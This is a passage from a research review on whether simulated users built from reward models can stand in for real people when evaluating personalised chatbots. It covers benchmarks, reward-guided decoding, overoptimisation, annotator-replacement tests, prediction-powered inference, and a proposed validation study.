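The simulated labels may have been more predictable than people's, and they also included 50 judgements of every pair of responses. PReF relies on this overlap because it begins by comparing how different people judged the same pair. PRISM's participants each had their own conversations and almost never judged the same responses, so collecting such data from people would require a new and expensive study. A method can therefore fail to transfer to real users even if each simulated judgement is realistic.

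### From predicting choices to writing answers

People use chatbots to get answers, so a personalised reward model is useful only if it improves what the chatbot writes. Training a separate chatbot for every person would be too expensive. Rezk and colleagues studied a cheaper approach, reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model influences each word fragment as a shared language model writes:

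$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here v is a candidate for the next fragment, y with the subscript is the answer so far, π is the language model's probability, r is the personalised reward and λ sets how much the reward counts. To test a guided model without having it write anything, they added up these scores for each of two existing responses and checked whether the preferred one had the higher total, a measure they call policy accuracy.

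On TL;DR, a reward model's accuracy barely predicted its policy accuracy. Kendall's τ between the two was 0.31 with the smallest of three language models and 0.08 and 0.09 with the others, so the two measures ranked 54% to 66% of pairs of methods in the same order. With only eight methods, correlations this small are indistinguishable from zero. One method, which gives each person a separate small network, predicted 77% of choices, but language models guided by it ranked only 50% to 55% of response pairs correctly, compared with 62% to 65% without guidance.

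LoRe was the exception, with 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. This result supports weighted sums, but it may not show that they match real people's preferences. Rezk and colleagues describe their TL;DR data as simple, binary stylistic preferences, and their best reward model reached 87%. Bose and colleagues never exceeded 67% on data from the same collection. The two teams evidently prepared the data differently, and a method that mixes a few reward functions is well suited to a population that splits neatly into two tastes.

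Reward-guided decoding is also a demanding use of a reward model, because it needs a score after every fragment, and most reward models are trained to score finished answers. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this problem but add that GenARM, a method designed to score fragments, showed the same gaps.

Barreto and colleagues had a reward model choose among up to 40 finished responses. Their simulated users preferred its choices to those of a global model, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew. But those users were formulas based on thirteen text measurements, so we don't know whether real people would have agreed.

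### Titles that people wrote

To measure what guided models write, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark of research papers' abstracts and titles. The model reads an abstract and writes a title, which the test compares with the researcher's own title. The reward models learned from preference pairs in which the researcher's title was preferred and a similar paper's title was rejected. The benchmark has 485 researchers for training and 126 new ones for testing, with about 49 pairs per researcher.

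The table gives results for the largest language model tested, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated title shares with the real one. The third column shows how often the guiding reward model scored a title above the unguided model's title.

| What guides the language model | Accuracy on title pairs | Wins, judged by the same reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
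| Nothing | – | – | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Global model, averaged over words | 84.7% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| GenARM (global) | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| Similar examples from the researcher, in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The global model and LoRe produced equally good titles even though their accuracy on the pairs differed by 19 points. The alternative version of LoRe was as accurate as the global model but wrote worse titles on average, although its results varied widely between training runs. Across methods, the correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative for every size of language model.

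Pref-LaMP is a narrow benchmark, since a title is only a dozen or so words and a researcher might prefer one she would never have written. The pairs may also reveal little about taste, because the rejected title belongs to a different paper. A global model that knew nothing about the researcher could pick the right title 85% of the time, presumably by matching it to the abstract. Pref-LaMP is therefore better evidence that high accuracy can fail to improve writing than that personalised rewards cannot capture taste.

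Showing the language model some of the researcher's earlier choices worked best for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but with the smallest model it was no better than giving no guidance. Barreto and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with simulated users. Given ten of a user's choices, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the user's other choices no better than chance, while the reward-feature method reached 70.5% accuracy and a global reward model 62.6%.

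The tasks differ too much for this to be a straightforward reversal. But Barreto and colleagues suspect that the chatbots ignored the examples and relied on their default standards for a good answer, which had little to do with adverb counts or the other measurements defining the users. Simulated users whose tastes resemble no real person's put any method that relies on knowledge of people at a disadvantage. An experimenter who trusted those users would have rejected the approach that later did best on text by real authors.

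### Grading with the reward model that guided the writing

The win rates in the table show why a reward model shouldn't be used to score text it helped produce. The global model scored 99.9% of titles higher with its guidance than without it, but their overlap with the real titles rose by only half a point. GenARM's titles won 99.8% of comparisons when GenARM scored them, but they overlapped slightly less with the real titles than unguided ones did.

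In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised text against small reward models and also scored it with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for people. The small models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

Even mild selection with a reward model makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. Suppose the model's score is the person's real liking for a response plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed across responses with a standard deviation of one point. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight responses then raises the average score by 2.0 points but the person's liking by only 1.0. Evaluating the choice with the same score would show twice the real improvement, while a different judge whose errors are unrelated to the model's would give the correct 1.0 on average. Training or guided decoding can inflate the apparent improvement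 further, because it can produce unusual text on which the reward model's errors are much larger.

With simulated users, it is easy to make the mistake of evaluating a chatbot with the same scores it was trained on. For example, a researcher might optimise a chatbot directly against PersonalLLM's ten base models, then evaluate its answers using the users' scores, which are weighted combinations of those models' scores. It is safer to train a new reward model on the users' choices, optimise the chatbot against that model, and keep the users' own scores for evaluation, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. The researcher can then detect when the chatbot is exploiting errors in the new model, but not errors in the simulated users, such as a preference for padding that all ten base models share.

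### Moving from synthetic preferences to people

The best evidence for transfer comes from studies that learned from simulated users and then tested the results on real people. PReF learned its base reward functions from its 84 persona-prompted users, then tested them with 28 volunteers, who each saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to those weights. The volunteers, who did not know about the two stages, preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

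This is a success for base functions that no person had helped to label. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, where PReF's answers won 80.2% of comparisons after ten choices from each simulated PRISM participant. That is 30 points above an even split, compared with 17 points for real people, although the prompts and base functions were different. The volunteers also seem to have varied in how much they benefited. If they had all benefited equally, 420 comparisons would have given a margin of error of about 4.5 points, less than half the reported one.

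The study lacks a comparison with answers adapted to somebody else. If most people like more detail than GPT-4o provides, answers rewritten for a different, randomly chosen volunteer might also win well over half the time. The 67% combines any such general improvement with the benefit of knowing the individual. The study also tested only one method on people, so it shows that something learned from simulated users can help real ones, but not that simulation ranks methods correctly.

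*FSPO* (2025), which trains a language model on synthetic preferences, reports a similar two-stage study and concludes that the training personalises the model to real users. Participants labelled a set of preference pairs, which the model then used as examples when answering new questions, and the study compared its answers with a baseline model's. The researchers averaged results over several sets of examples for each simulated user, but cost limited them to a fixed set for the human participants. The human result therefore depends more on the particular examples chosen.

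Other attempts at transfer have failed. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua spent a month trying to train a model to write replies as Reddit users would. They trained one version on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward, which measured how closely the model's replies matched the target replies in meaning, rose steadily on the synthetic data and barely moved on the real data. Someone who saw only the synthetic results could easily have concluded that the algorithm worked.

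They attribute the difference to the greater variety of human replies. GPT-4o mini's synthetic replies were about as predictable to another language model, Qwen3-8B, as its own, while human replies ranged much more widely. Real people mocked the original post or analysed how Reddit works, which the synthetic users rarely did. This experiment tested simulators that write text, whereas reward-model users only choose between responses. But a population built from ten reward models with similar training could also be easier to learn than real people, because its preferences may vary less.

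### Changing only the simulator

If conclusions depend heavily on which simulated users a researcher picks, at least some of those conclusions must be wrong about real people. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured this dependence for AI agents that handle customer requests. Seven language models took turns playing the customer, while the agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and the 375 tasks in telecoms, retail, banking and air travel stayed the same. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulated customer, and from 0.588 to 0.886 in retail. The agent attempted each task only once with each customer, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a spread that large.

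These simulators hold conversations and are not reward models. The study also measures whether they follow their instructions, not whether they resemble people. Even so, it shows that a final score can stay the same while what the experiment tests changes. In telecoms, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated customers, although one followed all its instructions in 47% of tasks and the other in 74%. The most common fault, volunteering information before the agent asked for it, hardly affected the agent's score but saved the agent about one tool call in successful tasks.

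The settings that create reward-model users can change results in a similar way, even though these users have nothing to disclose. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.1 cut LoRe's lead over the global model from 7.4 points to 2.8. VPL beat the global model by 1.5 points at α = 0.01 but lost to it by 0.8 at 0.1. At α = 0.001, Bose and colleagues found VPL and the global model level, while Zhao and colleagues found VPL two points behind. Zhao and colleagues' test had only 2,000 choices in all, compared with 2 million in Bose and colleagues' test. Results on human data are also mixed. On TL;DR, VPL beat the global model when each rater supplied 100 choices for training, but lost to it when each supplied 150.

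## What would a proper validation against real users require?

In a proper validation, real people would judge the same responses that the simulated users score. Researchers would then check whether weights fitted to some of each person's choices predict the rest. Nobody appears to have done this for weighted mixtures of reward models, although the study outlined here needs only 300 people and about £11,400 in wages.

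### The claim and the people

A testable claim about simulated users names the people, the task and the comparison. "The simulated users are realistic" is too vague to test. A researcher could instead claim that, among British adults who use a chatbot every week, a mixture of ten base reward models fitted to 40 of a person's choices predicts that person's other choices better than a global reward model does. A researcher who only wants a test environment would make a different claim, such as that simulated users rank eight personalisation methods in the same order as these adults do, and either claim could be true without the other.

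Researchers should also decide in advance how large an improvement would count as success. A study like this produces dozens of comparisons between people and simulated users, on length, tone, age groups and so on, and the two will match on some of them by luck.

### What the participants judge

Suppose the 300 participants are divided into 30 groups of ten, and everyone in a group judges the same 60 preference pairs. This gives 1,800 shared pairs with ten human judgements each. Shared pairs are needed to measure how much people differ from one another. PersonalLLM also has ten base models, so researchers could compare how people split with how reward models split, without the distortion that small panels cause. Each participant also writes 20 prompts of her own and compares two answers to each, because people's own questions are closer to ordinary use.

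The shared pairs can come from PersonalLLM's stored responses if researchers draw two of the eight responses to each prompt at random. Pairing the best with the worst would leave out the close decisions that real people often face. The responses also have to differ in ways that people care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a language model's default responses to a prompt are so alike that methods struggle to learn people's preferences from them. The paper's Community Alignment dataset therefore uses sets of responses that were generated to differ from one another. A few pairs that differ only in length or tone would help separate preferences for length and tone from preferences for quality.

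To estimate the self-consistency ceiling, each participant also judges five of her pairs three more times, on later days and with the responses in a different order. Two judgements per pair are not enough, because if they match 80% of the time, the ceiling could be 80% or 89%, depending on whether her inconsistency is concentrated in some pairs or spread evenly across all of them. A third judgement doesn't help, because with two options the rate at which all three match follows from the rate at which two do. Four judgements can distinguish the two cases, because they would split two against two on 15% of pairs if she chooses at random on some pairs and is certain about the others, but on only 6% if she is slightly unreliable on all of them.

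That makes 95 judgements per person. At two minutes each, they take a little over three hours and cost £38 at PRISM-X's rate of £12 an hour.

### Fitting the weights

For each participant, researchers fit weights to 40 of her 80 different pairs and keep the other 40 for the test. Any repeats of a pair must stay in the same half, or the test would include choices that the simulator has already seen. The fitted model is

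$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{10} v_{i,b}\,\frac{RM_b(x,y) - RM_b(x,y')}{s_b}\Big), \qquad v_{i,b} \ge 0, \qquad w_{i,b} = \frac{v_{i,b}}{\sum_{c} v_{i,c}}$$

Here s_b is the standard deviation of base model b's scores, so a model with widely spread scores doesn't get extra influence. The w values are the person's weights. The sum of her v values measures how closely her choices follow the weighted score, and is near zero if she chooses at random. Ten numbers are a lot to estimate from 40 choices, so the fitting procedure should pull each person's values towards the average participant's. Researchers should also repeat the fit with negative weights allowed. If this clearly improves predictions, PersonalLLM's formula excludes preferences that real people have.

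The accuracy of the fitted users means little without comparisons:

| Alternative way to predict the test choices | What it would mean if the fitted user did no better |
|---|---|
| A global reward model trained on other participants | Individual weights add nothing |
| The single base model that best fits the person's first 40 choices | Mixing models adds nothing |
| Weights fitted to a different participant | The weights contain nothing personal |
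| The choice of one other person in the group | A stranger's choice is as good a guide |
| The majority choice of the other nine people | The simulator knows no more than what is popular |

The comparison with a different participant's weights has a precedent in research on conversational simulators. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes a method that turns a real person's conversation into instructions for a language model, which then plays that person. Swapping the instructions between people lowered a language-model judge's score for similarity to the right person from 0.38 to 0.21. The 0.17 difference is the part of the similarity that depends on knowing the individual.

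Testing on new topics would also be informative. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) separates a description of a user's goal from a description of their behaviour, and tests whether the behaviour carries over to tasks the simulator has not seen. For reward-model users, researchers could fit the weights on questions about travel and food and test them on questions about health. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that people's weights change with the topic. Every simulated run should also count, because keeping only the best one raises the score. Before Mehri and colleagues improved the descriptions, the average fidelity score was 3.41 out of 10 for a single simulated conversation and 4.42 for the best of three.

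### More people or more choices?

If a simulator predicts 65% of a person's choices, 20 test choices measure that accuracy with a standard error of 0.11, and 400 choices with one of 0.024. With 20 choices, her measured accuracy could easily be anywhere from 45% to 85%. But most claims are about a population, and there the number of people matters more. The standard error of the average accuracy across m people with n test choices each is

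$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\Big(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}\Big)}$$

The formula separates variation between people from variation within one person's choices, as the bound by Barreto and colleagues does. The table shows four ways to divide 12,000 test choices, assuming an average accuracy of 65% and a standard deviation between people of ten percentage points.

| People | Test choices each | Standard error of the population average | Standard error for one person |
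|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 400 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 300 | 40 | 0.7 points | 7.5 points |
| 600 | 20 | 0.6 points | 10.7 points |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.4 points | too large to be useful |

Even with unlimited choices from 30 people, the standard error of the average would be 1.8 points, because those 30 might be unusually easy or hard to predict. Barreto and colleagues' bound is another reason to recruit more people, because for a fixed total number of choices it is lowest with one choice per rater.

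A study that fits weights to individuals needs enough choices from each person to estimate those weights. Three hundred people, each making 40 choices for fitting and 40 for testing, is a reasonable compromise between the number of people and the number of choices per person. If the fitted users and the global model give different predictions on 20% of pairs, and the benefit of fitting varies by about five points from person to person, the study would measure the average benefit to within about one point. With 50 people, the margin would be 2.4 points, which is larger than many published differences between personalisation methods.

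Forty test choices are too few to tell whether the simulator works for a particular participant. Researchers can still use them to estimate how much accuracy varies across the population, by calculating how much variation chance alone would produce and subtracting it. To identify which individuals the simulator fails for, they could ask 30 volunteers to make 400 test choices each, which would take each volunteer about 13 hours.

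### Spread, preferences and rankings

To test whether simulated users split as people do, researchers would compare the share of people who prefer one response with the share of simulated users who do, for each pair of responses. Asking ten people about each pair gives only a rough estimate of the true share. If 70% of the population prefers one response, the squared error from sampling ten people averages 0.021, about twice the squared error of a simulator that misses the true share by ten percentage points. Researchers therefore have to subtract the expected squared sampling error from the measured squared error before they judge the simulator.

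*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses this kind of error as an equivalent number of human respondents. A simulator is worth r respondents if its predicted shares are as accurate, on average, as a poll of r random people. For a choice between two responses, r is p(1 − p) divided by the average squared error, where p is the true share. When 70% of people prefer one response, a simulator that typically misses by 20 points is worth about five people, and one that typically misses by ten points is worth 21.

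Bang and colleagues tested sixteen language models, not reward models, on predicting survey results. On 961 older survey questions, each model was worth between 6 and 23 respondents. The best weighted combination of all sixteen was worth only 25, because the models shared most of their errors. Bang and colleagues also prove a limit on how many respondents a mixture can be worth if none of its weights are negative. PersonalLLM uses mixtures of this kind, although it mixes scores rather than predicted shares. The limit was 31 respondents for these sixteen models, and it gets closer to the worth of the best single model as the models' errors overlap more.

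Their results also show why researchers shouldn't validate one simulator against another. When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time.

For preferences about length, formatting and tone, researchers would fit the same regression to the choices that real and simulated users make on the same pairs, then compare the average coefficients and their spread. The spread needs correcting because estimation error inflates it. If people's true length coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.30 and each estimate has a random error of 0.40, the estimated coefficients will have a standard deviation of 0.50. Simulated users with noiseless choices and long histories have smaller estimation errors, so they could look less varied than people even if their tastes varied just as much. Giving simulated users realistic noise and the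 same number of choices as people would make the comparison fair.

Simulated users can match people in these ways and still lead an experiment to the wrong conclusion. Kantharuban and Mueller distinguish a simulator's resemblance to people from its outcome calibration, which is whether an AI agent succeeds and fails with simulated users as it does with real ones. Simulation methods ranked differently on the two criteria. Reward-model users write nothing, so measures of how natural messages sound don't apply to them, but outcome calibration does.

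To test whether simulated users rank personalisation methods as real people do, researchers would train each of about eight methods twice, once on the participants' choices and once on the same number of simulated choices, and compare the two rankings. Eight methods form 28 pairs. The pairs that matter most differ clearly in the human data but by only a few points, since even a crude simulator can separate a good method from a terrible one. The methods should rest on different assumptions about people, and at least one should allow tastes to change with the topic. Including a deliberately useless method, such as always predicting the longer answer, would also help show whether simulated users reward bad methods.

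Validating methods that write answers requires a second round, in which each participant compares an answer adapted to her with one adapted to another participant. If the benefit varied by ten percentage points from person to person, 20 comparisons from each of the 300 people would give a margin of error under two points.

### Is the simulator as good as another rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a language model can replace human raters in labeling data. The test also works for any other simulator that makes choices. It needs at least three people who have all judged the same 50 to 100 items.

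Suppose Ada is one of five people judging pairs of answers about Italy. Researchers set her choices aside and use the other four people's choices as the standard. On one pair, three of the four prefer the Naples answer. The simulator also picks Naples, so it agrees with 75% of them, while Ada picks the Colosseum and agrees with 25%. Across all the pairs, researchers count how often the simulator does at least as well as Ada and how often she does at least as well as the simulator. They then test whether the simulator's rate is higher, after a small allowance for its lower cost. They repeat this with each of the other four people set aside, and correct for running several tests. The simulator passes if it beats at least half of the five people.

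In most preference data, different people judge different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a fixed panel. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human judgements each, replaces one of the three with the simulator's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the simulator passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. About 100 items are often enough. Across 20 datasets, the 18 language models tested passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and 47% with the best of several prompts.

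Neither test is enough for personalisation, because both reward agreement with the group. A program that always gave the most popular answer would do very well but be wrong about everyone with a minority taste. Omar and colleagues propose two stricter versions. In one, a simulator also fails if it makes the panel agree more than people do, which would catch a program that always follows the majority. In the other, the simulator must pass separately within each group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four language models passed with all the raters pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

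The test also becomes meaningless when people barely agree. Omar and colleagues measure agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In their simulations, a program that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on MultiPref, a dataset of choices between chatbot responses, was 0.28. Agreement on the contested pairs that matter most for personalisation could easily be below 0.2.

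### Correcting simulated choices with human ones

A simulator that is too inaccurate to replace people might still reduce the number of people a study needs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions without assuming that the predictions are any good. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people prefer a personalised answer to a generic one. She has human choices for n pairs and simulated choices for those pairs and N others. Her estimate is

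$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde s_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde s_j\Big)$$

Here s is 1 if the person preferred the personalised answer and 0 otherwise, s with a tilde is the simulator's choice, and λ sets how much the simulator counts. Suppose people prefer the personalised answer in 61% of 200 pairs, while the simulator chooses it in 68% of the same pairs and in 70% of 10,000 others. The simulator favours the personalised answer too much, but the difference between its two figures suggests that the 200 pairs suited that answer slightly less than usual. With λ at 1, the researcher adds this two-point difference to 61% and gets 63%. The simulator's bias cancels out because it raises both simulator figures equally.

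Setting λ to 1 can do harm if the simulator is poor, because it adds the simulator's random errors to the estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose λ from the data, so that a useless simulator gets a value near zero and the estimate falls back on the human choices alone. With the best λ and unlimited simulated choices, the human sample is in effect larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

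where ρ is the correlation between the human and simulated choices. If people and the simulator each prefer the personalised answer about half the time, ρ is twice the simulator's accuracy minus 1.

| Simulator's accuracy | Correlation | Best-case gain | What 200 human choices are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 1.1 | 220 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 267 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.8 | 556 |

Global reward models predict about 64% of real choices in PRISM. At that accuracy, even a million simulated choices would increase the effective size of a human sample by less than 10%. People's inconsistency limits how much better simulators could help. If it caps accuracy at 80%, a simulator that always picked the response a person truly prefers would have a correlation of 0.6 with her choices and would multiply the effective sample size by about 1.6. A simulator that gives probabilities could do better. If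 the person is certain about 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, a simulator that gave the correct probability for every pair would multiply the effective sample size by 2.5. This is a good reason to keep the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always recording the higher-scoring response as the choice.

The method requires the human and simulated choices to cover the same kinds of people and prompts. Human choices from British students cannot correct simulated choices meant to represent Brazil. The formula also treats every human choice as independent, but 200 choices from 20 people provide less information than 200 from 200 people. The method corrects only averages, so it can improve an estimate of how often personalised answers win but can't determine what a particular person wants from a chatbot.

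Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an automated judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can more than double the effective number of human labels. This limit applies when a researcher uses simulated users to test a personalised reward model that predicts people better than the simulated users do. In the paper's experiments with language models as judges, the effective number of labels more than doubled only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

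They also show that a high agreement rate guarantees little without such a correction. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can overrate one method by ten points and underrate another by ten, so it could reverse a real difference of up to 20 points. In an extreme case, every method tested is right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The better a method is, the more often it disagrees with the judge, so the judge ranks the methods in reverse order.

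Bang and colleagues found that giving a simulator a few real survey results improved it more than combining it with other simulators. On recent weekly polls, their strongest language model by itself was worth 31 respondents. Combining it with twelve other models added the equivalent of 1.5 respondents. Putting the real results of three other questions from the same survey in its prompt added 7, and giving it the results for half the survey added 19. Reward-model users have no prompt to put such results in, but researchers could use human choices on some pairs to adjust the weights of the whole simulated population before using it on other pairs.

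### What existing data can and cannot provide

Researchers could start without recruiting anyone by using the Community Alignment dataset, which contains about 233,000 comparisons by representative samples from five countries and records who made each one. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Where those people saw the same responses, researchers could measure how their choices split and run Omar and colleagues' test. Many raters contributed several conversations, which is enough data to attempt a rough fit of ten weights.

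The dataset has limitations for this purpose. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and a base reward model might judge Hindi text inaccurately for reasons unrelated to anyone's preferences. Researchers wrote some of the prompts, and raters wrote others after being told to discuss something that was important to them or reflected their values. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another dataset about values, keeps only the prompts that raters wrote themselves, leaving 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil. That choice makes sense for studying values, but people also use chatbots for practical tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

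PRISM has more detailed profiles, and its participants wrote their own prompts, but they almost never judged the same responses as one another. *PLURAL* also criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and for lacking diversity in values.

WildChat, a public log of ordinary chatbot use, shows what people ask when nobody is paying them, but it doesn't record choices between responses or reliably identify users. Zhang and colleagues grouped its conversations by hashed IP address, which gave 98,334 apparent users, or 16,573 after they kept only active users writing in English. A family sharing a connection would appear as one person with inconsistent tastes, and someone who moves between home and work could appear as two people. According to Kirk and colleagues, widely used preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena also lack stable user identifiers.

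| Data | Identifies who chose | Several people judge the same responses | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Yes | For some prompts | Recruited raters, many discussing their values |
| PRISM | Yes | Almost never | Paid participants, own prompts |
| Chatbot Arena | Not reliably | Rarely | Volunteers comparing chatbots |
| WildChat | Roughly, by internet address | No choices recorded | Ordinary use |

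Barreto and colleagues point out that a number linking each person's choices is enough to identify the chooser without a name. What people write is harder to anonymise, because they mention their employers, illnesses and relatives. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by using shared prompts and asking for consent to link each person's sessions, as Kirk and colleagues did. People also seem to prefer being asked about their preferences. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

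Any human sample also goes out of date. Among the people who took part in both PRISM and PRISM-X, the share using language models daily rose from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Nearly all said their earlier description of how an AI should behave still held, yet 47% edited it when given the chance, mostly in small ways. The share who wanted personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%. People can keep the same general principles and still choose differently between responses, so some participants should return after several months, when researchers can test whether the weights fitted to their earlier choices predict their new ones.

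### Which behaviour counts as a preference?

People's behaviour can differ from their stated preferences. In PRISM-X, participants said they would pay the most for the chatbot they rated highest in 72% of cases, although the payments were hypothetical. The chatbot they spoke to first or wrote the most to was their favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

Behaviour doesn't always reveal what people want. Someone may write more to a chatbot because she enjoys the conversation, or because it keeps misunderstanding her. A stated choice has its own problems, since it has no consequences for the person making it and a paid rater may hurry. Reward models learn from stated choices, so it is fair to test a reward-model user against those first. Predicting which chatbot people will keep using requires a separate test. Researchers could let participants keep one chatbot for a month and record whether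 they return to it. They would have to specify beforehand which measure their claim is about, because a simulator will probably match at least one of several.

### How much evidence would be enough?

In a test environment, simulated users should favor the same method as real users for nearly all pairs that differ clearly in the human data, including pairs only a few points apart. They don't have to match particular people. The agreement should extend to methods that nobody used when designing the simulation, and the ranking should survive reasonable changes to α and to the amount of noise. A simulation that fails for close pairs could still be useful for discarding bad methods, if the researchers using it publish the smallest difference at which it is reliable. A new method that makes different assumptions about people would need a new comparison with real users.

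To replace raters, fitted users must also be faithful to individuals. They should predict a person's choices better than the majority vote of other people does, and come close to the self-consistency ceiling. They should pass the stricter versions of Omar and colleagues' test. Their errors should be unrelated to anything the study measures, such as age or response length. Researchers have to compare the direction of the errors as well as their number, because a simulator can be equally accurate for younger and older people and still produce a false age gap.

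A study with 300 people could measure the difference in directional error between two equal halves of the sample to within about three points. For a minority of 15 people, the margin would be about seven points, which is too wide to rule out a serious bias. If the simulator is meant to replace the judgements of small groups, the study would have to recruit many more of their members than a representative sample contains. The study would also need a new random sample of human choices whenever the chatbots change, because a simulator that was accurate for the old responses may make different errors on the new ones.
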